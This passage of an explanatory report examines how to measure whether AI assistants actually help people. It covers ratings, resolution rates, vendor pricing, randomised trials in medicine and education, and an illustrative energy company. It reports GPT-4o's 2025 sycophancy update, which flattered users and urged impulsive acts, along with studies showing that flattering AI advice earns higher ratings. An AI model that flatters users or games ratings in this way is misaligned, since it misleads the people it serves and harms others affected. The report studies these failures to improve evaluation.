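One standard correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so the company would test each of the 20 at 0.25%. A less strict method, which Zhou and colleagues used to compare types of task, limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps reported. Both make real gaps in small groups harder to detect. The company could instead treat each gap as provisional and test it on a new sample the following week, when a false alarm would have only a 5% chance of recurring.

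Combining characteristics makes the problem of small groups worse. Five languages, four age bands and two categories of disability give 40 groups, many of them tiny. But the biography experiment found the largest decline among users who were both less educated and non-native speakers, so looking at each characteristic separately could understate the harm. The company should choose in advance a few combinations where it has reason to expect worse performance. It can also act without statistics when a transcript shows the assistant mocking a customer's English.

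### Should everyone get the same answer?

Paired tests treat a difference between two replies as a possible fault, but people with different needs may be better off with different replies. Eloundou and colleagues point out that a chatbot can't reliably infer a person's gender or race from a name, which is a reason to ignore such associations, but that adapting a reply to the likely user may make it more useful on average. They give the example of a model recommending an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. Some users would welcome that and others would find it insulting.

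The energy company faces the same question when a customer writes in hesitant English. She has shown a need for simpler language, so a reply in short sentences may help her, but a test for identical outputs would mark it as a failure. If the assistant used short sentences because her surname looked foreign, it would be guessing her needs from a stereotype. The company could reduce guessing by asking customers whether they would like a simpler explanation.

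Some parts of a reply should not vary. Two customers on the same tariff should be told the same price, the same refund rights and the same instruction to leave the house if they smell gas. Equal content is a reasonable test for these parts, and software can check much of it. Wording, length and language can vary, provided that customers in each group understand the reply. The company can test understanding by asking a random sample of customers what they plan to do next.

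Equal outcomes are also an incomplete standard. Customers with large debts may solve fewer of their problems even with excellent help, because they lack the money to pay. If outcomes differ between two groups, the company should compare customers with similar requests and debts, and read their conversations, before attributing the gap to the assistant. If the gap remains among similar customers who received equally accurate replies, the company should check whether they could understand and act on those replies.

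## What do ratings, return visits and resolution rates measure?

Finding out what customers understood takes time, so most operators rely on reactions their product already records. Good or bad service can produce any of these reactions, and the log rarely shows which one did.

| Signal | Good event that can produce it | Bad event that can produce it | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | The answer solved the problem | The assistant agreed with a mistaken complaint | The many customers who never rate |
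| Thumbs-down | The assistant correctly told her the bill was right | It quoted a wrong price | Customers who did not notice the error |
| High survey score | The company corrected the bill | She does not yet know that the correction failed | Customers who are busy or struggle with the survey's language |
| Rephrased question | The first answer helped her ask something more precise | The first answer was useless | Customers who gave up after one attempt |
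| Closed window | She had what she needed | She gave up | Nobody, but the log gives no reason |
| Copied text | She used a good explanation in a letter to her landlord | She passed on a wrong price | Customers who read the answer and copied nothing |
| Return visit | She trusts the assistant with a new question | The old problem is back | Customers who phone instead or change supplier |
| Long conversation | The assistant worked through a complicated bill | It went round in circles | Customers who left early |

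Another weakness of ratings and surveys is that people choose whether to respond. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI and paid about 70% of them, but only around 2% of the people it emailed responded. A low response rate does little harm if the people who respond resemble those who don't, but they often differ.

Suppose 75,000 of the energy company's 100,000 weekly conversations satisfy the customer and 25,000 do not (again, the figures are illustrative). If 1% of satisfied customers and 4% of dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the company gets 750 thumbs-up and 1,000 thumbs-down, so only 43% of its ratings are positive. If it then starts asking for a rating whenever a customer types "thanks", and the share of satisfied customers who leave one rises from 1% to 3%, the positive share rises to 69% even though customers are no happier than before.

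Behavioural signals, such as repeated questions, avoid this problem because they cover every customer who uses the assistant, but they don't cover those who have stopped using it.

### How a fault raised Bing's numbers

Users' behaviour can also be misleading as a measure of quality. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more adverts, which looked relevant beside the bad results. Both changes looked like improvements, since Bing was trying to increase its share of searches and its revenue.

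To find a better measure, the researchers split the number of queries into parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

Total queries can rise even when users come back less often. Suppose an average user has 10 sessions a month and makes 2 queries in each, for a total of 20. A session ends after 30 minutes without activity. If a bug cuts sessions to 9.7 but raises queries per session to 2.3, the total rises to 22.3. Kohavi and colleagues recommend increasing sessions per user, because satisfied users come back more often. Queries per session should fall, but only if users still complete their task, since a fall can also mean that they gave up.

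*Introduction and Motivation*, Kohavi, Tang and Xu's book chapter on online experiments, describes an overall criterion at Bing that weighs revenue against measures of user experience, including sessions per user. To judge a single search, Bing counted a click as successful if the user did not come back within 20 seconds, according to a speaker in a talk published by VWO. This rule identifies users who quickly leave a useless page, but not those who read a wrong answer and believe it.

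People can choose a different search engine every time they search, so frequent visits to Bing suggest that they like it. Customers usually contact an energy supplier because something has gone wrong, so the energy company can't assume that more visits are better. Fewer visits to the assistant could mean that bills have become clearer, or that customers have lost faith in it and are phoning instead. A count of visits can't distinguish between these explanations, so the company also needs to know why customers came back.

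### Working through a resolution rate

Support teams often report a resolution rate, the share of conversations that the assistant resolved by itself. The simplest version counts every conversation that ended without involving a member of staff. In an illustrative week, 70,000 of the company's 100,000 conversations end this way. But in 14,000 of those, the customer returns with the same problem, and in another 5,600 the customer gives up.

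| What counts as resolved | Conversations | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No member of staff took part | 70,000 | 70% |
| Also, the customer did not return with the same problem | 56,000 | 56% |
| Also, the customer did not give up | 50,400 | 50.4% |

The assistant failed to solve 28% of the problems that the simplest version counts as resolved.

The company can find most of the 14,000 by matching accounts across chats, emails and phone calls, then checking whether the customer raised the same problem. The measured resolution rate depends on how long the company waits for customers to return. If 5,000 return within 24 hours and 9,000 within 72 hours, the rate is 65% after one day, 61% after three and 56% once all 14,000 have returned. A customer whose corrected bill is still wrong may not find out until the next bill arrives, so the company will miss her if it waits only a few days.

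Customers who gave up leave no such record, so the company has to ask them. If staff phone a random 400 of the 56,000 customers who did not return, and 40 say they gave up, the company can estimate the total at 5,600, give or take about 1,600. People who gave up may be less willing to take the call, which would make the true number higher.

A company can raise its resolution rate by making staff harder to reach. Suppose it moves the "talk to a person" button to the bottom of a menu. Now 78,000 conversations end without reaching staff, but 19,000 of those customers return and 10,000 give up, so the assistant solves 49,000 problems. The resolution rate rises by eight points, but the assistant solves 1,400 fewer problems than before, and 8,000 fewer conversations reach staff who might have helped.

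Repeat visits can inflate the rate further. If a customer asks about the same bill in three separate chats and closes each one without reaching staff, the simplest version of the rate counts three resolutions. The company can avoid this by counting problems instead of conversations, but it then has to decide when two chats concern the same problem.

### What support vendors charge for

Some companies that sell support assistants now charge per resolution, so the definition of a resolution affects what customers pay as well as the reported resolution rate. Sacra's *AI support moves to per-resolution pricing* puts the usual price at about $0.99 to $1.50, compared with $10 to $15 for a case that a person handles.

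For its support agent, Fin, the software company Intercom charges a monthly base fee that covers the first 50 outcomes, then $0.99 for each additional one. An outcome is usually a resolution, which is "confirmed" if the customer replies with something like "Ok thanks" and "assumed" if she leaves after an answer without asking for more help. Silence for 24 hours is enough for Intercom to assume a resolution. Intercom acknowledges that it therefore charges for a customer who leaves in frustration without saying so.

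Intercom does not charge if the customer asks for a person, if Fin detects her frustration and hands her over, or if she ignores a clarifying question. If she later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom deducts the charge, even in a later billing period. It does charge for some conversations that staff finish, when the client has set up a procedure that ends in a planned handover. The number of outcomes on an invoice can therefore exceed the number of resolutions.

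Zendesk, which also sells support software, waits 72 hours for any follow-up and then has a language model read the conversation. If the model judges that the assistant met the customer's request, the resolution is "verified"; otherwise, it is only "contained". Under Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, conversations that fail this check do not use up a paid resolution. But in that document, the check for messaging happens two hours after the first message by default, so a client should ask which waiting period applies to its account. Under other Zendesk rules, a conversation counts as unresolved if the customer starts a live chat, submits a contact form, requests a callback or replies that they still need help.

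Using a judge model to check the text can detect when an assistant never answered the question, but it can't establish whether a promised payment plan exists. The check also has the same sources of error as any other use of a judge model. The vendor runs the check, and the result determines the vendor's income.

My AskAI's *Zendesk AI Pricing Explained* lists Zendesk's price as $1.50 per resolution for clients who commit in advance and $2.00 for those who pay as they go. Aissist reports that Zendesk changed how its dashboard defines the automation rate, which raised the rate without changing clients' bills. Both companies compete with Zendesk, so buyers should confirm these claims.

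Definitions like these can change what the energy company pays for the same service. Suppose the company used Fin, and Intercom counted all 70,000 conversations as resolutions. Intercom would charge $69,300, excluding the base plan. If all 14,000 returning customers reopened their old conversations, Intercom would deduct those resolutions and the charge would fall to $55,440, or $1.10 per solved problem. If they phoned instead, Intercom would deduct nothing, and each solved problem would cost about $1.38. At Sacra's lower figure of $10 per case, the company would also spend $140,000 on staff to handle the calls.

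The assistant could still save money, because having staff handle all 70,000 cases would have cost $700,000. But part of the saving comes from the 5,600 customers who gave up with their problems unsolved, at a cost to the company of 99 cents each.

### When users prefer the worse answer

Ratings can also reward an assistant for the wrong behaviour, such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and please the user. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that the company released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

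OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company thought the ratings had probably increased the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It did not measure their effect separately, so they may explain only part of the increase.

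OpenAI's offline evaluations before the release generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare users given a new version with users of the old one, the people who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

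The A/B tests used thumbs ratings, preferences between paired answers, and usage patterns, so they were a weak check on a model that OpenAI had just trained to earn good ratings.

Two days of early usage data, internal signals and user feedback made the problem clear. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

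#### Experiments with flattering advice

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much flattery alone raises ratings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues isolated the effect in three experiments with 2,405 people (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026). In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where most people would blame them, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

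Participants rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher for quality and were 13% more willing to return for similar advice. They also became 25–62% more convinced that they were right and 10–28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. These percentages are changes in average scores on seven-point scales. The effects on conviction and willingness to repair the relationship were smallest in the live conversations, which most resemble ordinary use. In an exploratory analysis of participants' messages to the other person, 50% of those who had read endorsing replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

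The researchers controlled which kind of reply people saw, so this is good evidence that endorsement caused the higher ratings. The experiments had no neutral condition, though, so part of the gap may come from people disliking criticism. Either way, a score that rises when the assistant avoids criticism will favour an assistant that never tells customers they are wrong. The experiments also measured what people intended to do after one exchange, not what they did later, and all the participants were in the United States.

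A customer of the energy company might complain about a charge that is correct. An assistant that agrees with her could get a thumbs-up, but she could then withhold the payment and be charged a late fee. An assistant that explains the charge would serve her better but may get a thumbs-down.

#### Ratings in live Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar pattern in 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, using Anthropic's Clio tool. It measured "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgments that were not their own, or to actions at odds with their values. The most common severe form, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations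 about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

The researchers studied ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the overall average.

When the transcript contained signs that harm had actually occurred, users who had adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up than average. But ratings were far below average when users had acted against their values or made judgments that were not their own. For instance, some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then regretted it and told Claude "it wasn't me". An operator that counted copied text as a success would have recorded a success when the user copied the draft.

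Some of this difference follows from the method, since regret was one of the signs the researchers looked for. The difference is still consistent with the idea that people can give a lower rating only for harm they notice. For example, someone who has come to believe a conspiracy theory thinks the conversation went well.

This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. The people who leave ratings also change over time. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential became more common in rated conversations during 2025, but could not determine why. The model may have made fewer basic mistakes, so that fewer people left ratings about them and other conversations became a larger share of the sample.

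They also tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer and helps to train an assistant. On 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, choosing the answers it scored highest did not substantially change the share of disempowering ones. The preference model was therefore less biased towards such answers than raw ratings would suggest, but it did little to prevent them.

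### What users cannot judge from experience

Even people who want to answer accurately may not know the answer. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared what 16 programmers believed about AI tools with how long their work took. The programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to either allow or prohibit the use of AI.

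The programmers predicted that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The programmers had just done the work, but none of them had done the same task with and without AI, so they had to guess how long it would have taken without it. The result applies to tools from early 2025 and to experts on large, mature projects.

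In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, including ten from the first trial. Those ten took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The trial therefore probably missed the developers and tasks for which AI saves the most time. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged some developers from taking part. METR thinks AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it has only very weak evidence of how much.

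People who believe AI speeds them up may therefore be right today, but the first trial still shows that a confident self-report can be wrong even about whether AI made the work faster or slower. In METR's 2026 survey, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a dashboard that matters little to their project. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

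The energy company should be similarly cautious if it asks customers whether the assistant saved them time, because they don't know how long a phone call would have taken instead.

People's opinions of an assistant can also improve with familiarity alone. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. One group's chatbot had access to earlier sessions, another's had details from a questionnaire, and the third's had no personal information. In all three groups, participants felt closer to the chatbot each day and found it more competent and useful, but their ratings of how appropriate its replies were did not change.

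Since these ratings rose even for the chatbot with no memory, they probably reflect repeated use more than any improvement in the replies. However, the topic changed every day and every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't separate familiarity from other effects of time. Participants whose chatbot had no personal information or remembered earlier sessions also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, a change that a satisfaction score for the chatbot would not have shown.

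An operator could mistake the effect of such familiarity for an improvement in the assistant. Suppose new users give the energy company's assistant an average of 3.8 out of 5 and regular users give it 4.2. If half the users are new, the overall average is 4.0. If fewer people join and only a fifth are new, the average rises to 4.12 even though the assistant hasn't changed. Comparing new users' ratings with those of earlier new users would avoid this error.

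### What user signals are good for

User signals are still very valuable despite these weaknesses. User feedback helped expose the GPT-4o problem within days, after OpenAI's formal tests had missed it, and user reports led Anthropic to the faults in Claude Code. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Surveys are cheap and cover many people, and METR says they can answer some questions that would otherwise be too hard to study.

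Signals are also plentiful enough to reveal a serious fault quickly. With 1,000 thumbs-down a week, the energy company gets about 143 a day, and chance alone would rarely change the daily count by more than 24. If a faulty update spoiled one conversation in ten, and 4% of the affected customers gave a thumbs-down, it would add about 57 a day, enough to notice on the first day. A fault that spoiled one conversation in 50 would add only 11 a day and might take a week to notice. The company would first have to allow for regular differences between weekdays and weekends.

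User signals are most reliable for things customers can observe. A customer knows whether she understood the reply, whether its tone annoyed her and whether she had to repeat herself, while staff reading the transcript can only guess. But she usually can't tell whether the assistant quoted the right tariff.

The company can test how informative each signal is by contacting customers some weeks later and checking whether their problems were solved. Very few customers leave ratings, so it should sample raters and non-raters separately, perhaps 200 who gave a thumbs-up, 200 who gave a thumbs-down and 200 who gave neither. Suppose the assistant solved the problem for 80% of the thumbs-up group, 35% of the thumbs-down group and 72% of the unrated group. A thumbs-up would then be only weak evidence of success, because the assistant solved nearly as many problems for customers who left no rating,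 while a thumbs-down would be a good reason to read the conversation. If the company later uses ratings to train or adjust the assistant, it should repeat the comparison, because thumbs-up ratings may increase without more problems being solved.

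## Do better outputs lead to better outcomes?

The company can contact customers some weeks later to learn whose problems went away, but this won't show whether a more accurate assistant would have solved more of them. The best evidence on that question comes from studies that measured both the quality of the work done with AI and what happened to people afterwards. Most are randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the AI system. In several, outcomes did not improve even though the outputs did.

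### What gets lost in conversation

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults written descriptions of a medical problem. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain it and choose a course of action on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Some participants consulted one of three chatbots, while the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

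The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each step:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model when it read the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned by the model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named by the participant in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first loss, about 26 points on average, came partly from missing information. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important symptoms. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

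The second loss, at least another 31 points, came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct, only slightly better than if they had chosen from the models' suggestions at random.

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of chatbot users named one, then about 47% of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do, which matters more to a patient, and about 43% of all participants chose correctly. The models alone chose correctly in 56% of cases, so a participant who followed their advice exactly would still often have been wrong.

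Two tests without human participants failed to predict these results. In several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about the relevant conditions, but fewer than 20% of the participants who used it answered correctly. When Bean and colleagues had language models play the patients instead, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but they did best on different scenarios than people did. Testing an assistant on simulated customers could similarly mislead an energy company.

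The data are from August to October 2024, and the models are several generations old. Newer models may ask better follow-up questions, which could reduce both losses. Greater medical knowledge would help less with naming conditions, because these models already succeeded about 95% of the time when given the full description. The participants also acted out a written case, and people with real symptoms may describe them differently.

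### Better decisions in Kenyan clinics

Less information should get lost when a trained professional uses the system. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built AI Consult, a tool that checks a clinician's notes during a visit. It uses GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with red for serious concerns.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits after Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Physicians reviewed a sample of the records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After an introductory month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other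 group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond. OpenAI funded the study and co-wrote the paper.

A second study at Penda, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), used patients' health as its main measure. It randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

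The table gives odds ratios, which compare the odds of an event with the tool to the odds without it. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Measure | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Comprehensive notes | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |
| High patient satisfaction | 1.02 | 0.70 to 1.49 |
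| Treatment failure | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The raw failure rate was slightly lower in the control group, but the adjusted odds ratio, which accounts for differences between clinics and clinicians, favours the tool. The uneven spread of the two groups across clinics probably explains the reversal. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the control group.

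The confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of treatment failure to an 8% increase. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, and the interval just excludes an effect that large. But if the tool reduces the odds by 23%, as the adjusted figure suggests, a trial this precise would find a statistically significant effect only about a third of the time. The tool may therefore help patients modestly or not at all.

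The trial may also have understated the tool's effect. It began four days after the 2025 study ended, in the same network, so some clinicians in the control group may already have learned from the tool.

The improvements in the table may also be overstated, because the reviewers judged what clinicians wrote, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes may make care look better than it is. More specific measures, such as correct antibiotic use and new diagnoses of high blood pressure, showed no clear improvement, though some of these comparisons involved few patients. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while the model cost four cents per patient.

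#### Advice that nobody acts on

Some of the potential benefit disappeared because clinicians did not follow good advice. Six family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and ignored the rest. The reviewers thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28% of cases.

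The 2025 study suggests that getting clinicians to respond to alerts makes a large difference. During the introductory month, about 35–40% of visits in the AI group ended with a red alert unresolved, a similar rate to the other group, where the software recorded alerts without showing them. The tool reduced treatment errors by only 4% that month, and the confidence interval included zero. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. Unresolved red alerts fell to 20% of visits in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other, while the reduction in treatment errors rose to 13%. The model was the same throughout, so an offline evaluation of its medical knowledge would have missed most of this improvement.

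### Benefits that would have come anyway

Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. The error rates that Korom and colleagues report imply that clinicians without the tool made a treatment error in more than half of visits. Yet only about 4% of the patients who answered the phone said they were not feeling better. Either most errors had little effect on short-term recovery, or the reviewers set a demanding standard. Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the later trial, says in NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) that many common conditions clear up by themselves, so even much better clinical reasoning may change outcomes very little.

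The energy company could overestimate its assistant's effect for the same reason. Suppose the assistant helps 700 overcharged customers send in a meter reading, and the company corrects all 700 bills. If the next routine reading would have corrected 600 of them anyway, the assistant added 100 corrections and shortened the wait for the other 600 customers.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) used a control group to study how often people follow a chatbot's advice. They had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while the control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, which had also received some advice.

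People who followed the advice reported a greater improvement in well-being than those who didn't, but people who followed advice about hobbies improved at least as much. People who were ready to make changes may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. An operator with a follow-up survey and no control group might mistake the improvement for proof that the advice worked. Overall, well-being at follow-up did not differ between those who had discussed a problem and those who had discussed hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse.

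The trial covers one conversation with an older model, and participants reported their own behaviour. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none.

The study does show how readily people act on a chatbot's advice. More than 60% of participants followed advice even when it concerned consequential, time-consuming or hard-to-reverse actions. The researchers had screened out potentially harmful replies, which made up 0.09% of the total. Even so, an operator can't assume that users will be more careful when more is at stake. Making an assistant more persuasive would help users who ignore good advice, as many did in the medical experiment, but harm those who trust bad advice.

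### Harm that appears later

An output can also improve while the user loses something that becomes apparent only afterwards. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two versions of GPT-4 in high school mathematics. One was an ordinary chatbot, and the other, GPT Tutor, gave hints without revealing the answer. The students later took an exam without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results, compared with students who never had AI:

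| | Practice problems solved correctly | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | No difference |

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch" during practice. A school that tracked only practice results would have thought both the ordinary chatbot and GPT Tutor were helping. Asking students would not have corrected the mistake. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, users of the ordinary chatbot felt they had learned as much as their peers, and users of GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better.

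Outcomes can also improve when outputs do not. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Students who were allowed to use AI wrote essays of about the same quality as the control group's. But on a test immediately afterwards, without AI, they scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the control group, which averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, and parts of the essays they wrote without AI were better. An operator that judged the tool by the first essays would have missed these gains.

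The results of the two experiments may differ because the students used AI differently. More than half of the undergraduates with access to AI asked it to explain concepts, which did not reduce their practice. Those who mostly had AI do the work wrote better essays with it, but that advantage disappeared when they wrote without it. The students chose how to use AI, though, so other differences between them may explain this pattern. Contractor and Reyes also cite a study of software engineers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with an AI assistant and then scored substantially worse on a test without it.

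Losing a skill matters less when the user never needed it. A customer who wants a payment plan has no reason to learn how to set one up. For the energy company, delayed harm is more likely to come from a plan that looks successful at first but fails months later because the instalments were too high.

### Gains for workers and for the people they serve

The clearest improvements so far are in people's work. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents whose employer gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies. Agents resolved 15% more issues per hour with the assistant. Less experienced and less skilled agents became both faster and better, while the quality of the most skilled agents' work declined slightly. Most agents got the tool between November 2020 and February 2021, according to NBER's *Measuring the Productivity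 Impact of Generative AI*, so even a very early language model could produce a gain.

The employer was the first to benefit from that gain. Customers also benefit if faster work shortens the queue, but the service each one receives may be much the same as before. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the earlier study found little average change in customer satisfaction or in the share of problems resolved.

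Their own randomised experiment at Alibaba, a Chinese online retailer, separates these effects. It involved 5,940 fairly new support agents and about 2.56 million chats. Access to an AI assistant reduced the time agents took to identify a problem by 7.9% and chat length by 1.1%. Customers' ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. But the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days, 38% across the whole study, did not change significantly.

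Low use does not fully explain this result. Agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats, but when Ni and colleagues estimated the effect of actual use, they found higher ratings and still no change in how often customers came back. Among the fifth of agents with the highest ratings before the experiment, ratings fell and more customers came back, a decline that the averages did not show. These agents handled several chats at once, and using the assistant made them spend longer away from each one, which may have disrupted a routine that had worked well.

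Medical note-taking is another area with measurable gains. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 238 physicians of two tools that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. Physicians who used Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%), while those who used Microsoft's DAX Copilot saved no significant amount of time. Surveys suggested less burnout with either tool, but larger trials are needed to confirm that. Physicians also reported occasional inaccuracies that mattered clinically.

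Drafting a note for a physician or suggesting a reply that an agent can send with one click saves time almost directly, so few later steps can cancel the gain. A customer's refund or a patient's recovery depends on many more steps, which probably helps explain why improvements in those outcomes are harder to find.

### Bottlenecks and effects on other people

At Alibaba, an agent may have to contact the seller or wait for approval before a customer gets a refund. An assistant that diagnoses the problem sooner doesn't speed up the approval. Ni and colleagues did not test whether this explains the unchanged rate of returns, but an illustrative week at the energy company shows how such a bottleneck can cancel an improvement:

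| | Old assistant | Better assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Customers with a wrong bill | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Customers who get correct instructions | 800 | 950 |
| Customers who follow them and send a reading | 480 | 570 |
| Bills the billing team has time to correct | 400 | 400 |

The share of customers who get correct instructions rises from 80% to 95%, but the number of corrected bills stays the same. The only visible change is a backlog that grows by 170 bills a week instead of 80. If the company hired enough staff to correct 600 bills a week, the better assistant would lead to 90 more corrected bills a week than the old one. Abandoning the assistant because outcomes had not improved would be a mistake, since the problem was the billing team's capacity.

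When capacity is limited, helping one person can also harm another. Suppose the company's engineers can make 300 visits a week, and the assistant helps its users book sooner. Customers who phone will then wait longer, and the company will help no more people in total. A comparison of the two groups would still make the assistant look beneficial, and the longer waits for people who phone would add to the apparent benefit. In the first Kenyan study, visits took a median of 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it, which could mean a longer wait for the next patient. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

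Some effects on other people don't show up in the user's own outcome. Cheng and colleagues found that people who read flattering advice became less willing to apologise. This harms the other person in the dispute. Similarly, unnecessary antibiotics can please a patient while adding to resistance, which makes antibiotics less effective for everyone.

A badly chosen outcome indicator can reward inappropriate prescribing. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines went elsewhere for more care, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. They suggest that patients judged their care by whether they got the medicine they wanted. The comparison was not randomised, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, a clinic that counted every patient who did not seek further care elsewhere as a success would have given worse prescribing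 a better score.

### The case for measuring the process

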